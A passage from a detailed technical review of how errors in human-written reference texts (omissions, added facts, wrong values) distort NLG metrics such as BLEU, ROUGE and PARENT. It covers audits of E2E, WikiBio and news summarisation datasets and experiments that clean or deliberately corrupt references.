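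All this assumes that human ratings are unbiased, which is doubtful for this data. The raters were crowd workers and researchers, and Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists often judge differently. The rating form also asked how adequately the output "expresses the meaning of the reference translation", so a rater who follows it will mark down a correct translation when the reference has left something out. Both the metric and the rater then score the translation too low, and the analysis counts the metric as right. One version of Saccenti and colleagues' model includes an error that both measurements share, which can raise the correlation between them. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both scores contain a shared error with half the true variance, the observed correlation is 0.67.

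If the human ratings don't depend on the reference, a small number of them can correct a biased metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, run the metric on the whole test set and collect human ratings for part of it. They use the rated part to estimate the error in the metric's score difference between two systems, then subtract that error. The result is unbiased, whereas scoring more sentences with the metric alone would not remove its bias. The share of human ratings this saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences. Random noise in the references lowers that correlation, so the method needs more human ratings but stays unbiased. An earlier version of the idea, in Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang's *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), cut the cost of human evaluation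 by only 7–13% for summaries and answers to questions.

### Several references protect right outputs and license wrong ones

An extra reference can also contain something false, like the one in the E2E data that puts Cotto in the city centre. For example, the accurate reference might be "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop by the river" and the false one "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop in the city centre". An output identical to the false reference has a BLEU score of 0.54 against the accurate reference alone and 1.00 against both. "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop by the river in the city centre" contradicts the input and arguably itself, but it scores 0.83 against both references because most of its n-grams occur in one or the other.

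A single wrong reference can give a wrong answer a perfect score. One question in the data that Chaganty and colleagues collected is about when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. The reference answer, 37 to 41 weeks, is wrong, and two systems that gave the same answer got a perfect ROUGE-L score. Such cases were rare. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 19 were wrong but scored above 0.5, whether or not the reference was at fault, while 815 were correct but scored below 0.5. Correct answers worded differently from the reference were a much bigger problem in that dataset than wrong answers that matched it.

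This is why researchers want several references. A correct output loses points only if every reference omits the price. If each of eight writers independently omits it a fifth of the time, that happens for fewer than three inputs in a million. But for 83% of inputs at least one of the eight omits the price, which is enough to give the faulty output full marks. The average gap between the correct and the faulty system therefore falls from 0.23 with one reference to 0.07 with eight. The ranking is safer, since reversing it would still require about half the references to omit the price, but BLEU barely penalizes the omission. If the writers always omit the price for the same inputs, eight references give no more protection than one.

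The effect depends on how the metric combines references. BERTScore usually takes the best score over the references, and ROUGE takes either the best or the mean. Taking the best works like BLEU here, so an error can go unpenalized if even one reference contains it. Taking the mean weights all references equally. In the Cotto example, the gap then stays at 0.23 on average however many references there are, and adding references only reduces the scatter.

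*References Matter* (2025) ranked the same summarization systems repeatedly, each time drawing different human summaries of the same documents as references. With one reference per document, the rankings by BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately from draw to draw. On a set of news summaries, ROUGE scored against the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. ROUGE was more stable when its scores were averaged across references, especially when there were many.

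## How many errors audits have found in data-to-text and summarisation references

How much semantic noise distorts a score depends partly on how common the noise is. Several teams have compared references with their inputs and found error rates from 0% to 77%. The rates vary partly because the datasets differ in quality, but also because the teams defined errors differently and some counted faulty references while others counted single slots or claims.

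### Restaurant descriptions

The best-known figure, that about 40% of the E2E references contain semantic noise, comes from Novikova and colleagues, who drew 50 pairs of input and reference at random from their own dataset. They found 30 references that expressed the input exactly, 11 that left something out and 9 that added something. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Many of the errors are also trivial. Often a reference omits only the word "restaurant", and few readers would notice that it is missing from "Loch Fyne provides French food near The Rice Boat".

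In 2019, Dušek and colleagues reported results of the same check for two older restaurant datasets. Of 50 references from SF Restaurants, three added something and none left anything out. All 50 from BAGEL matched their inputs exactly. Inputs in SF Restaurants average 2.6 slots, against 5.7 in E2E, so its writers had fewer chances to leave something out. BAGEL's inputs average 5.5, so input length doesn't explain why its references have so many fewer errors than E2E's. E2E workers could skip a slot without penalty, which may be part of the reason.

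The slot error rates already given for E2E, 17.69% in the training references and 11.49% in the test references, come from the slot-matching script that Dušek and colleagues used in their study of semantic noise. A script can check the whole dataset, but they also checked its accuracy by hand on 200 training references. It was wrong on 4.2% of the slots, which is large next to the 11.49% measured in the test references. It got at least one slot wrong in 39 of the 200 references (19.5%). For example, it failed to recognise "with a price range of £20" as a statement about price.

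Most of the script's mistakes seem to be false alarms about omissions. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, corrected the inputs of the entire dataset by hand and counted the errors as they went:

| | Training references (42,061) | Test references (4,693) |
|---|---|---|
| Slots missing from the text | 10,931 | 1,315 |
| Slots added in the text | 10,028 | 16 |
| Slots with a wrong value | 9,290 | 945 |
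| All errors as a share of input slots | about 13% | about 7% |
| The script's slot error rate | 17.69% | 11.49% |

The last two rows differ by between four and five points in both sets, about what you would expect if the script had wrongly reported a slot as missing in 4.2% of cases.

The cleaned version of E2E supports this reading. Dušek and colleagues made it by using the script to rewrite each input to match its reference, so the script detects no errors in it. Toyama and colleagues still counted 1,412 errors in its test set. In 745 of these, the text states a fact missing from the input. The original test set had only 16 such cases, so the script must have deleted most of these facts from the inputs after failing to detect them in the texts.

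Toyama and colleagues concede that their manual corrections may not be exhaustive, and they don't report how many people checked each text or how often the checkers agreed. Their totals also depend on what they count as an error. By their count, the enriched dataset, a third version of the training data, has slightly more errors than the original (31,004 against 30,249), and most of them are added facts. These errors probably reflect disagreement about what belongs in an input as well as mistakes.

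In the table, the training references contain about one added slot for every four texts, but the test references contain only about one for every 300. This difference is too large for conventions to explain. Test inputs leave fewer of the eight attributes empty (1.1 on average, against 2.5), so their writers had fewer to add, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Researchers score systems against the test references, so the reference errors that affect E2E scores are almost all omissions and wrong values.

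All of these slot counts miss invented details outside the eight attributes, such as the Tuscan Beef at £10.50. Software that tests whether the input logically implies the text can catch some of them. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes such a check, which agreed with a slot-matching script on more than 90% of E2E system outputs. It flagged phrases like "with full service", which the script ignored, but it wrongly rejected "cheap" as a description of a price below £20.

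Slot-matching scripts are also more accurate on system outputs than on references, because neural systems tend to stick to common phrasings. When Dušek and colleagues checked 400 system outputs by hand, they found only two that the script had misjudged. Using a script to compare the error rates of a system and the human references therefore makes the human writers look worse than they are.

Careless omissions also occur outside E2E. Dušek and colleagues summarise a 2017 corpus for which Howcroft and colleagues had people paraphrase existing texts. The writers dropped about 5% of the slots and changed the values of about 10%, and only 61% of the corpus contained all the intended facts and no others. They made these errors even though they started from finished sentences, a much easier prompt than a list of attributes or a picture.

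Eric and colleagues corrected MultiWOZ 2.0, a dialogue dataset about travel bookings. They changed the labels that record what the user wants at each point, and the corrections affected about 40% of the dialogue turns. This often-quoted figure doesn't measure the share of reference replies that contradict their input.

### Biographies

In WikiBio, where nobody wrote the reference from the input, the main problem is added facts. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked crowd workers whether everything in a biography's first sentence could be inferred from the infobox. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority found unsupported information in 62% of the references. One of these references calls Michael Dahlquist "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". His infobox lists drums as his instrument and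 Seattle as his birthplace, but no band.

The workers often disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two workers gave the same answer about two thirds of the time, compared with slightly more than half if they had guessed in the same proportions. The 62% is therefore a rough figure, though no plausible correction would make it small.

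Dhingra and colleagues noticed that the other 38% of references, which have no unsupported facts, tend to leave out much of the table. Counting both kinds of error would give a figure well above 62%.

Dhingra and colleagues also had workers compare pairs of texts for 1,100 tables and pick the better summary, then used these choices to compute a score for each source of texts. The references scored 0.20, the best neural system 0.40 and a template-based system −0.19. But they instructed workers to penalise a text for including information from outside the table, even if it was true and valuable. This rule gives a system that sticks to the table an advantage over a Wikipedia editor, who never had to follow it.

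### News summaries

Three teams have audited XSum, the BBC dataset. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from the test set and trained their annotators over two pilot rounds. Three annotators per article marked the unsupported words in its reference. Maynez and colleagues counted a reference as faulty only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so their result is conservative.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had three crowd workers judge each summary as faithful or unfaithful to its article, using 100 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DailyMail. Tejaswin and colleagues labelled their 600 examples themselves. Two of their three noise categories, "Entity Missing" and "Evidence Missing", cover references that contain a name, date or idea missing from the article. The third covers references that break off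 or have nothing to do with the article.

| Audit | What makes a reference faulty | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | any word that all three annotators marked as unsupported | 76.9% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | a verdict of "unfaithful", averaged over three workers | 63% | 16% | – |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | an unsupported name, date or idea, or a broken-off or unrelated text | 55% | 18% | 44.5% |

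The XSum figures differ by more than 20 points, partly because of sampling error. Zhang and colleagues' 63% could be off by ten points in either direction. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in criteria. Maynez and colleagues' annotators counted a reference as containing an error if even one word was unsupported, whereas the workers who gave one verdict on the whole sentence may have let small additions pass. In all three audits, most XSum references contained something the article doesn't support. The two results for CNN/DailyMail are close together and far lower.

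A reference can contain claims the article doesn't support without being false. Maynez and colleagues separated references that bring in outside information (73.1%) from those that misrepresent something in the article (7.4%), and a few did both. Even the second group includes harmless cases. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has technically gone beyond the text.

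The same team asked annotators to use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unsupported statements in system-written summaries were true. Even for the best system, more than 90% of the outside information was wrong. The team did not check the references because these were "presumably factual", which is a reasonable guess about BBC journalists, so the audit does not show how many XSum references contain false statements.

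Maynez and colleagues also ran a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. It labelled 32.8% of the references as following from their articles and 20.0% as contradicting them, nearly three times the share that the annotators had marked as misrepresenting the article. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

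Counting unsupported words also ignores omissions. In Tejaswin and colleagues' scheme, a reference that omits the article's main point still counts as sound if everything in it is supported. The best evidence on omissions comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study in which labellers rated CNN/DailyMail summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave the reference summaries 5.54 and a simple baseline, the first three sentences of each article, 6.23.

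The baseline summaries were about 50% longer, which helps because longer summaries cover more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at equal length the baseline would have scored 5.68, only slightly better than the references. But they were surprised that some references did so badly, so they read the labellers' explanations. The baseline had won by three points or more in 20 of 143 comparisons, and the reference had won by that much in only seven. Of the 20 losing references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 added information that wasn't in it, so at least three did both.

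Stiennon and colleagues attribute the omissions to how the references were produced. News sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset leaves the headline out. A highlight that omits information in the headline therefore works on the web page but is a poor summary of the article alone. Judging by the 13 cases in 143, this flaw affects perhaps one in ten references, and it will recur throughout the dataset because it comes from the collection method.

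References can also be factually correct but hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues reproduce one from CNN/DailyMail that begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store" and mentions the brand, Hermès, only in its last sentence. The CNN/DailyMail references scored 3.20 for coherence on a five-point scale, while the best instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 4.15. On XSum, only one of the systems they tested, a very small version of GPT-3, scored lower than the references for faithfulness. When they showed the instruction-trained model five XSum references as examples, the share of its summaries that workers judged faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

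Partly because of results like these, some researchers no longer use the references to study factual errors. The dataset in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but four small language models write the summaries and GPT-4o marks the unsupported passages. This avoids the flawed references, although the accuracy of the labels depends on GPT-4o.

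### Newer summarisation datasets

Not all human summaries are as poor as those in XSum and CNN/DailyMail. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared references from five more recent datasets with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers who didn't know which summary was human-written ranked the reference above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. They also rated the references as more faithful.

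The same team checked the summaries automatically. Four published methods each split a summary into single claims and looked for evidence for every claim. In one version of the test, the only permitted evidence was the source document. The share of supported claims, averaged over the four methods, was:

| Dataset | Source and summary | References | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurLexSum | EU laws and their official summaries, in 24 languages | 85.0% | 78.7% |
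| CNNSum | Chinese web novels and editors' synopses | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| DiverseSumm | several news articles on one event | 81.6% | 75.1% |
| VISTA | recorded scientific talks and the papers' abstracts | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| SciNews | research papers and news articles about them | 68.9% | 74.1% |

SciNews is the exception because its writers explain research to the public and add background that the paper leaves out. When Liu and colleagues also allowed evidence from the web, the SciNews references rose to about the level of the other four datasets and overtook the models. Much of their unsupported content was therefore true. Maynez and colleagues did not run this test on XSum, and the result may not carry over to BBC news.

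Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated human summaries because they accepted only the source as evidence. That explains the result on SciNews, but on the other four datasets the references beat the models even when only the source counted. Most of the difference from earlier studies probably has more to do with why the texts were written. Official summaries of EU laws and editors' synopses of novels summarise the whole document, unlike the opening sentence of a news story.

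All four automatic methods relied on GPT-5.4 to split the summaries and judge the claims, so they are likely to share its mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent checks would be. GPT-5.4 also wrote one of the five sets of competing summaries. The crowd workers' ratings support the same overall result, so GPT-5.4's judgement is unlikely to have produced it. However, a reported 15% of unsupported claims could include many supported ones that GPT-5.4 failed to match to the source.

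### Slots, claims and whole references

An error rate per slot or per claim is always lower than the rate per reference, since one error is enough to spoil a reference. The hand check of the E2E script shows how far apart the two can be, with 4.2% of slots wrong but 19.5% of references affected. If a share *q* of the slots is wrong, each reference covers *k* slots and the errors fall independently of one another, then

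$$\text{share of references with an error} = 1-(1-q)^k$$

For *q* = 0.042 and the training set's average of 5.5 slots, this comes to 21%, close to the observed figure.

The formula also reconciles the E2E audits. Toyama and colleagues found that about 7% of the slots in the test references are wrong, which at 6.9 slots per input would put an error in roughly 39% of the references. The training set's slot error rate of 13% would put one in about 54%. The 40% from the original sample of 50 is therefore compatible with these much lower slot error rates. The real shares of references with errors are probably somewhat lower than the formula suggests, because a careless worker tends to make several mistakes in one text, which concentrates the errors in fewer references.

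Long summaries are the most likely to contain an unsupported claim. If 15% of the claims in EU summaries lack support and each summary makes ten claims, then 80% of the summaries contain at least one unsupported claim. That is slightly more than the 76.9% for XSum, whose references are single sentences. If each XSum reference makes three or four claims, between 31% and 39% of the claims lack support, at least twice the rate in the EU summaries.

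The types of error counted matter as much as the unit. The E2E figures include omissions, additions and wrong values. The 62% for WikiBio covers only additions, and most of the errors counted in XSum are also additions. Omissions are harder to define in summaries because every summary leaves out most of the article, so an auditor has to decide which points were important enough to include.

### Error rates and rankings

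Auditors cannot tell whether errors change how systems rank just by comparing references with their inputs. In one dataset, though, one kind of error is rare enough to rule out the simplest way this could happen.

In the Cotto example, omissions that fall at random reverse the order of two systems only when about half the references omit the same fact. Toyama and colleagues counted 1,315 missing slots in the 4,693 E2E test references, so at most 28% of the references could lack any one attribute. If other facts behave roughly like the price in the Cotto example, random omissions would narrow the gaps between E2E systems without reordering them.

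The other danger is that a system omits a fact for the same inputs as the references do. An audit of the references cannot rule this out, whatever error rate it finds. Someone would have to compare the omissions in the references with those in each system's outputs, input by input.

The same gap exists for added facts. In Maynez and colleagues' sample, 73.1% of the XSum references added outside information, as did 63% to 72% of the summaries from each of the four systems. These similar rates don't show that added facts in the references raise the systems' scores. Most of the systems' additions were false and the journalists' were presumably true, so the two would seldom have matched word for word. A system occasionally guesses right, as one did with the year of the 2016 London mayoral election. Researchers would have to score the systems again with the unsupported facts removed from the references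 to learn whether such matches decide a ranking.

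## What happened when data-to-text references were corrected or discounted

For the E2E restaurant data, Dušek and colleagues did something close to this kind of rescoring in their study of semantic noise. They kept the texts and used a slot-matching script, with patterns tuned on 500 examples, to rewrite each input to match its text. For example, the Cotto reference gave the wrong location and no price, so its input now lists the city centre and no price. The script also introduced errors, such as deleting the price from an input because it had missed "a price range of £20" in the text.

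Dušek and colleagues then trained two generators. TGen, the baseline system of the E2E contest, is a neural network that writes several candidate sentences for each input. A second network, the reranker, picks the candidate whose facts best match the input. They also ran TGen without a reranker, and with the slot-matching script as the reranker. The other generator, SC-LSTM, has a learned gate that controls which slots it expresses as it writes the sentence.

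Dušek and colleagues trained both generators on the original and the cleaned data. They also trained TGen on two partly cleaned sets, one with inputs corrected only where the text omitted a slot and the other only where it added one. They tested every version on both the original and the cleaned test sets and averaged the results over five training runs.

### Fewer slot errors, the same BLEU

These are the main results on the original test set, where the references still had all their faults:

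| Generator | Training data | SER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, no reranker | original | 15.94% | 63.37 |
| TGen, no reranker | cleaned | 0.97% | 65.87 |
| TGen, standard reranker | original | 4.27% | 66.41 |
| TGen, standard reranker | only additions corrected | 3.09% | 66.23 |
| TGen, standard reranker | only omissions corrected | 0.53% | 67.00 |
| TGen, standard reranker | cleaned | 0.12% | 66.24 |
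| TGen, script as reranker | original | 1.80% | 67.06 |
| TGen, script as reranker | cleaned | 0.03% | 65.97 |
| SC-LSTM | original | 31.51% | 39.11 |
| SC-LSTM | cleaned | 29.37% | 38.52 |

With its standard reranker, TGen made 97% fewer slot errors after training on cleaned data. On average, the number of outputs with every slot right rose from 496 to 625 out of 630. Cleaning the data also helped more than adding the reranker. In a blind manual check of 100 outputs from each version, Dušek and colleagues found 22 missed slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. SC-LSTM hardly improved, and they suspect that it needs placeholders for more of the values than E2E allows.

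Noise in the training references does make a generator omit facts, at least for TGen. The improvement after correction may not be due to accuracy alone, because rewriting the inputs also raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, and a generator may learn more from varied examples. Dušek and colleagues favour accuracy as the explanation but leave separating the two effects to future work.

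Nearly all the improvement came from correcting omissions, although the training references contain almost as many added slots as missing ones. One likely reason is that many test inputs specify all eight attributes, which leaves a generator little to add.

For TGen with the standard reranker, BLEU fell by 0.17 points while the slot errors nearly disappeared. BLEU is somewhat sensitive to omissions: without the reranker, cleaning lowered SER by 15 points and raised BLEU by 2.5. At that rate, the four-point drop in SER with the reranker would correspond to a gain of about 0.7 BLEU points, which a small change in phrasing could easily hide. An output also loses little for an omission that one of its references shares, and these inputs have more than seven references each.

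The three reranking options and four training sets give twelve versions of TGen. The version with the lowest slot error rate (SER) ranks eighth by BLEU. BLEU and SER rank 40 of the 66 possible pairs in the same order, but 21 of those 40 pairs include at least one of the two worst versions, which have SERs above 13%. Among the other ten versions, the two metrics agree on only 19 of 45 pairs, slightly fewer than the half expected by chance.

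Among the other reference-based metrics, only NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer n-grams, rose after cleaning with the standard reranker. ROUGE-L fell from 69.17 to 67.85. Dušek and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign of slightly worse fluency. However, their manual check found 14 slight disfluencies in the 100 outputs before cleaning and five after, which suggests that fluency improved, though these numbers are small.

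These results do not prove that omissions in the references lowered BLEU scores. The retrained generators may also have worded their outputs differently, and nobody rescored those outputs on the same inputs with corrected references.

### BLEU on the cleaned test set

On the cleaned test set, TGen's BLEU is only about 40, mostly because the references are grouped differently. The original test set has 4,693 references for 630 inputs, or about 7.4 each. When the script rewrote the inputs, references that had shared an input were often split between different inputs. The same 4,693 texts now belong to 1,847 inputs, about 2.5 each, so each output has far fewer references to match. The inputs also vary more in length. TGen trained on the original data makes about as many slot errors on the cleaned test set as on the original (4.05% against 4.27%), but its BLEU is 39.23 instead of 66.41. Scores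 are therefore comparable only within one test set.

On the cleaned test set, BLEU agrees better with slot accuracy. Cleaning the training data raised BLEU from 39.23 to 40.73 for TGen with the standard reranker, and from 36.85 to 40.19 without one. BLEU and SER order 52 of the 66 pairs of system versions the same way, and 31 of 45 when the two worst versions are excluded. This is consistent with mismatched references having been part of the problem. After cleaning, a reference without a price belongs to an input without a price, so an output that wrongly omits the price no longer gets full marks for matching it.

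However, better references may not explain all of the improvement. The cleaned training data also had inputs like those in the cleaned test set, and the script that repaired the inputs also counted the slot errors. BLEU still ranks some versions wrongly. TGen trained with only the omissions corrected has a higher BLEU score than TGen trained on fully cleaned data (41.57 against 40.73) but makes about twice as many slot errors.

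BLEU and accuracy also diverged in a recent experiment on *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset that pairs Wikipedia tables with sentences describing selected cells. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), fine-tuning the language model LLaDA on ToTTo gave the best BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. But the tables supported the pretrained model's output considerably more often than the fine-tuned model's, according to a model that tests whether a text follows from its source. This test looks for unsupported statements, so a sentence that omits half the facts can still pass.

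*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared systems that turn small sets of linked facts into text. Two LLM judges found 12–23% of outputs unfaithful for the two systems fine-tuned on references and 2–10% for four models that were only prompted. This is weak evidence that the references were at fault, because the fine-tuned systems mostly failed by garbling whole outputs. The low rates for the prompted models are also doubtful. People marked nine outputs from one of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, as unfaithful, but one judge flagged only one of the nine and the other flagged none.

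### Later repairs of E2E

*DART* (2020), a larger data-to-text collection, included the cleaned data because the cleaned inputs and texts were supposed to match strictly. GEM, a suite of text generation benchmarks, also uses the cleaned data, but according to its data card, about 20% of the examples may still have mismatched slots, compared with 40% in the original data.

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* compared the script's verdicts with expert labels on 200 human-written texts. The script flagged every faulty text, but 22% of the texts it flagged were correct.

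These false alarms changed the kind of noise in the test set. In the audit by Toyama and colleagues, the cleaned test references have only one missing slot left but hundreds of added ones, the reverse of the original. Scoring against the original references tends not to penalize omissions. The cleaned references contain facts that are not in the input, which lowers a faithful system's score and may reward a system that guesses them. When only the omissions were corrected, TGen was trained on texts with added facts, which may be why its BLEU was higher than after full cleaning.

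Toyama and colleagues corrected the inputs by hand instead, which avoids this problem. But they also edited the texts, changing American spellings to British ones, "20 quid" to "£20", and prices such as "£23" to "£20-25" to match the input's categories. They fixed more than 3,700 typos in inputs and texts and removed about 1,500 duplicate pairs. More uniform references are easier to match, so BLEU on this version would probably be higher even if the system were no better. Toyama and colleagues didn't train a generator on the data, so we can't tell from their work how the ranking of systems would change.

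Researchers still use the E2E dataset. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on E2E and three other datasets and compared five metrics. Metrics that compare meaning reflected quality better than BLEU did. Those trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT, could detect omissions that a plain comparison of sentence vectors often missed.

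### PARENT: discounting what the table does not support

Repairing WikiBio in this way would be much harder, because its tables have no short list of attributes to search for. Dhingra and colleagues therefore left its references as they were and changed the metric. PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) compares the output with both the reference and the table. It gives credit for correct facts that the reference omits and disregards facts in the reference that the table doesn't support.

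PARENT first gives each n-gram *g* a weight *w(g)*, which estimates how well the table supports it. In the simpler of two versions, the weight is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. If the table contains "drummer" but not "Silkworm", the weight of "drummer Silkworm" is 1/2. The other version learns from a training set which words tend to occur with which table entries.

Precision measures how much of the output is right. Let *c(g)* be the number of times *g* occurs in the output, *r(g)* the number of times in the reference, and *m(g)* the smaller of the two. For n-grams of length *n*,

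$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} \left[m(g) + \big(c(g)-m(g)\big)\,w(g)\right]}{\sum_{g} c(g)}$$

An n-gram that matches the reference gets full credit, as in BLEU, and one that doesn't match still gets credit *w(g)*. Recall against the reference measures how much of its supported content the output covers:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g} m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g} r(g)\,w(g)}$$

Here "Silkworm" on its own has a weight of zero, so leaving it out does not lower the score. For both quantities, PARENT takes the geometric mean over n-gram lengths 1 to 4.

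A separate recall against the table, *E_r(T)*, checks each entry for the longest sequence of its words that also occurs in the output in the same order, divided by the length of the entry, and averages over the entries. The parts are then combined as

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{PARENT} = \frac{2E_pE_r}{E_p+E_r}$$

The exponent λ sets how much weight the table gets. By default, 1 − λ is the reference's recall against the table, so a reference that omits more of the table gets less weight. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6.

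Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the metric with the biography of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His band, Silkworm, is in the reference but not in the table. All three outputs below also give his dates correctly.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

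The invented band gets the best BLEU score because the sentence around it resembles the reference. PARENT puts the three in the right order.

An omission in the reference is harder to discount. The input in the Cotto example has four facts (the name, coffee shop, cheap, riverside), and a reference such as "Cotto is a coffee shop by the river" leaves out the price. The default λ is 0.5 because this reference covers two of the four entries word for word.

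| | "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop by the river" | "Cotto is a coffee shop by the river" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| PARENT precision | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Recall against the reference | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Recall against the table | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| PARENT | 0.77 | 0.83 |

PARENT narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.06, but the output without the price still scores higher. The word "cheap" now earns credit, but it also separates "a" from "coffee", which lowers recall against the reference. The correct output would score higher only if λ were above about 0.64. Neither output gets credit for the location, because "river" and "riverside" are different words. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their simple models miss paraphrases.

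### How well PARENT agrees with people

To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues calculated its system-level correlation with the crowd workers' choices between biographies for two groups of models. One group has four models of very different quality, including a template. The other has 13 settings of the best neural model, whose outputs are all fluent and differ mainly in how much information they include and how accurate it is.

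| Metric | Four different models | 13 settings of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 |
| PARENT, word-overlap version | 0.912 | 0.763 |

Because ROUGE's correlation is negative, a developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would tend to pick a worse one. PARENT's large advantage depends on the table. Its average correlation over the two groups falls from 0.838 to 0.168 without the weights *w(g)*, and to 0.328 without recall against the table.

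Of the 13 settings, BLEU agreed with the workers least when the test set contained only references that the table fully supported, so discarding the biographies whose references add facts would not have improved BLEU's agreement with them. BLEU penalised outputs that were fuller than these incomplete references, but the workers did not. PARENT's correlation with the workers' judgments stayed high whatever the mix of references.

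There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. A correlation over four models can change a lot if one model is replaced. PARENT also had an advantage because its principle is close to the workers' instruction to penalise anything from outside the table. On pairs of single texts, PARENT gave the higher score to the text people preferred about 60% of the time, compared with 55.6% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

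The gain is also smaller when the references are good. In the WebNLG dataset, people wrote texts from short lists of facts, and these references usually cover everything in the input. For nine systems tested on WebNLG, the version of PARENT that learns word associations had an average correlation of 0.846 with ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning, compared with 0.815 for BLEU. PARENT's advantage was in meaning (0.877 compared with 0.775), while BLEU was slightly better on grammar and fluency.

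*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rival metric and tested PARENT again on both datasets. PARENT's correlation with ratings of meaning on WebNLG was 0.64, against 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio it was 0.095, not significantly different from zero and barely above BLEU's 0.081. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 0.912. The WikiBio test had 200 examples and only three systems, so it must have compared scores of single texts, where Dhingra and colleagues had also found little agreement.

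The rival metric generates questions from the table and checks whether the output gives the same answers, and vice versa. Its correlation for meaning on WikiBio was 0.182, which was weak but the only significant result. A version that used the reference instead of the table did worse on both datasets (0.152 against 0.182 on WikiBio, 0.710 against 0.735 on WebNLG). Rebuffel and colleagues suspect that inaccurate references are the reason.

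Agreement with people's overall preferences also may not show which qualities a metric measures. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that in data-to-text generation, people's scores for fluency hardly correlate with their scores for coverage of the data. A metric can therefore agree with one set of scores and be nearly useless for predicting the other.

PARENT still gives full credit to an n-gram in the output that occurs in the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to come up with the band name "Silkworm" by itself. That holds for band names, but less so for nationalities or occupations, which a system can often guess.

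*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) avoids errors in the reference with PARENT-T, which calculates precision and recall against the table alone. But a list of table values like "Cotto coffee shop cheap riverside" then gets a perfect score, and a proper sentence scores lower because the table doesn't contain words like "is" and "by". Dhingra and colleagues had kept the reference in PARENT's recall to stop systems from scoring well by copying out the table.

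*ToTTo* modifies PARENT to calculate recall against only the highlighted cells of a table, because its writers describe only those cells. The original metric would reward a system for mentioning other cells. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) counted nine papers that considered PARENT and one that explored PARENT-T.

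## What metrics do when references are corrupted on purpose

Faulty references tend to belong to difficult passages, so a low score may be due to the difficulty of the passage rather than the faulty reference. Researchers can separate the two effects by deliberately corrupting good references and scoring the same outputs before and after, so that any change in the score comes from the corruption.

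### The REBEAL experiment

The most systematic test of this kind for translation is *REBEAL*. Its team started from WMT24++, a set of English texts from social media, news, speech and literature with translations that people had post-edited. They took 705 segments in each of three target languages (German, Chinese and Korean) and damaged the references in seven ways:

- Typos: they scrambled or deleted characters in 30%, 60% or 90% of the text.
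- Source copy: they replaced 30%, 60% or 90% of the text with pieces of the English source.
- Wrong language: they replaced the reference with a translation into another of the target languages.
- Wrong sentence: they replaced it with a neighbouring segment from the same document.
- Added content: they appended a neighbouring segment.
- Reversed meaning: GPT-5.5 added or removed a negation.
- Swapped names: a program found the names of people, places and organisations, and GPT-5.5 supplied different ones of the same kind.

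As a check, native speakers compared 300 pairs of clean and damaged references per language. They preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of cases and judged the rest to be ties.

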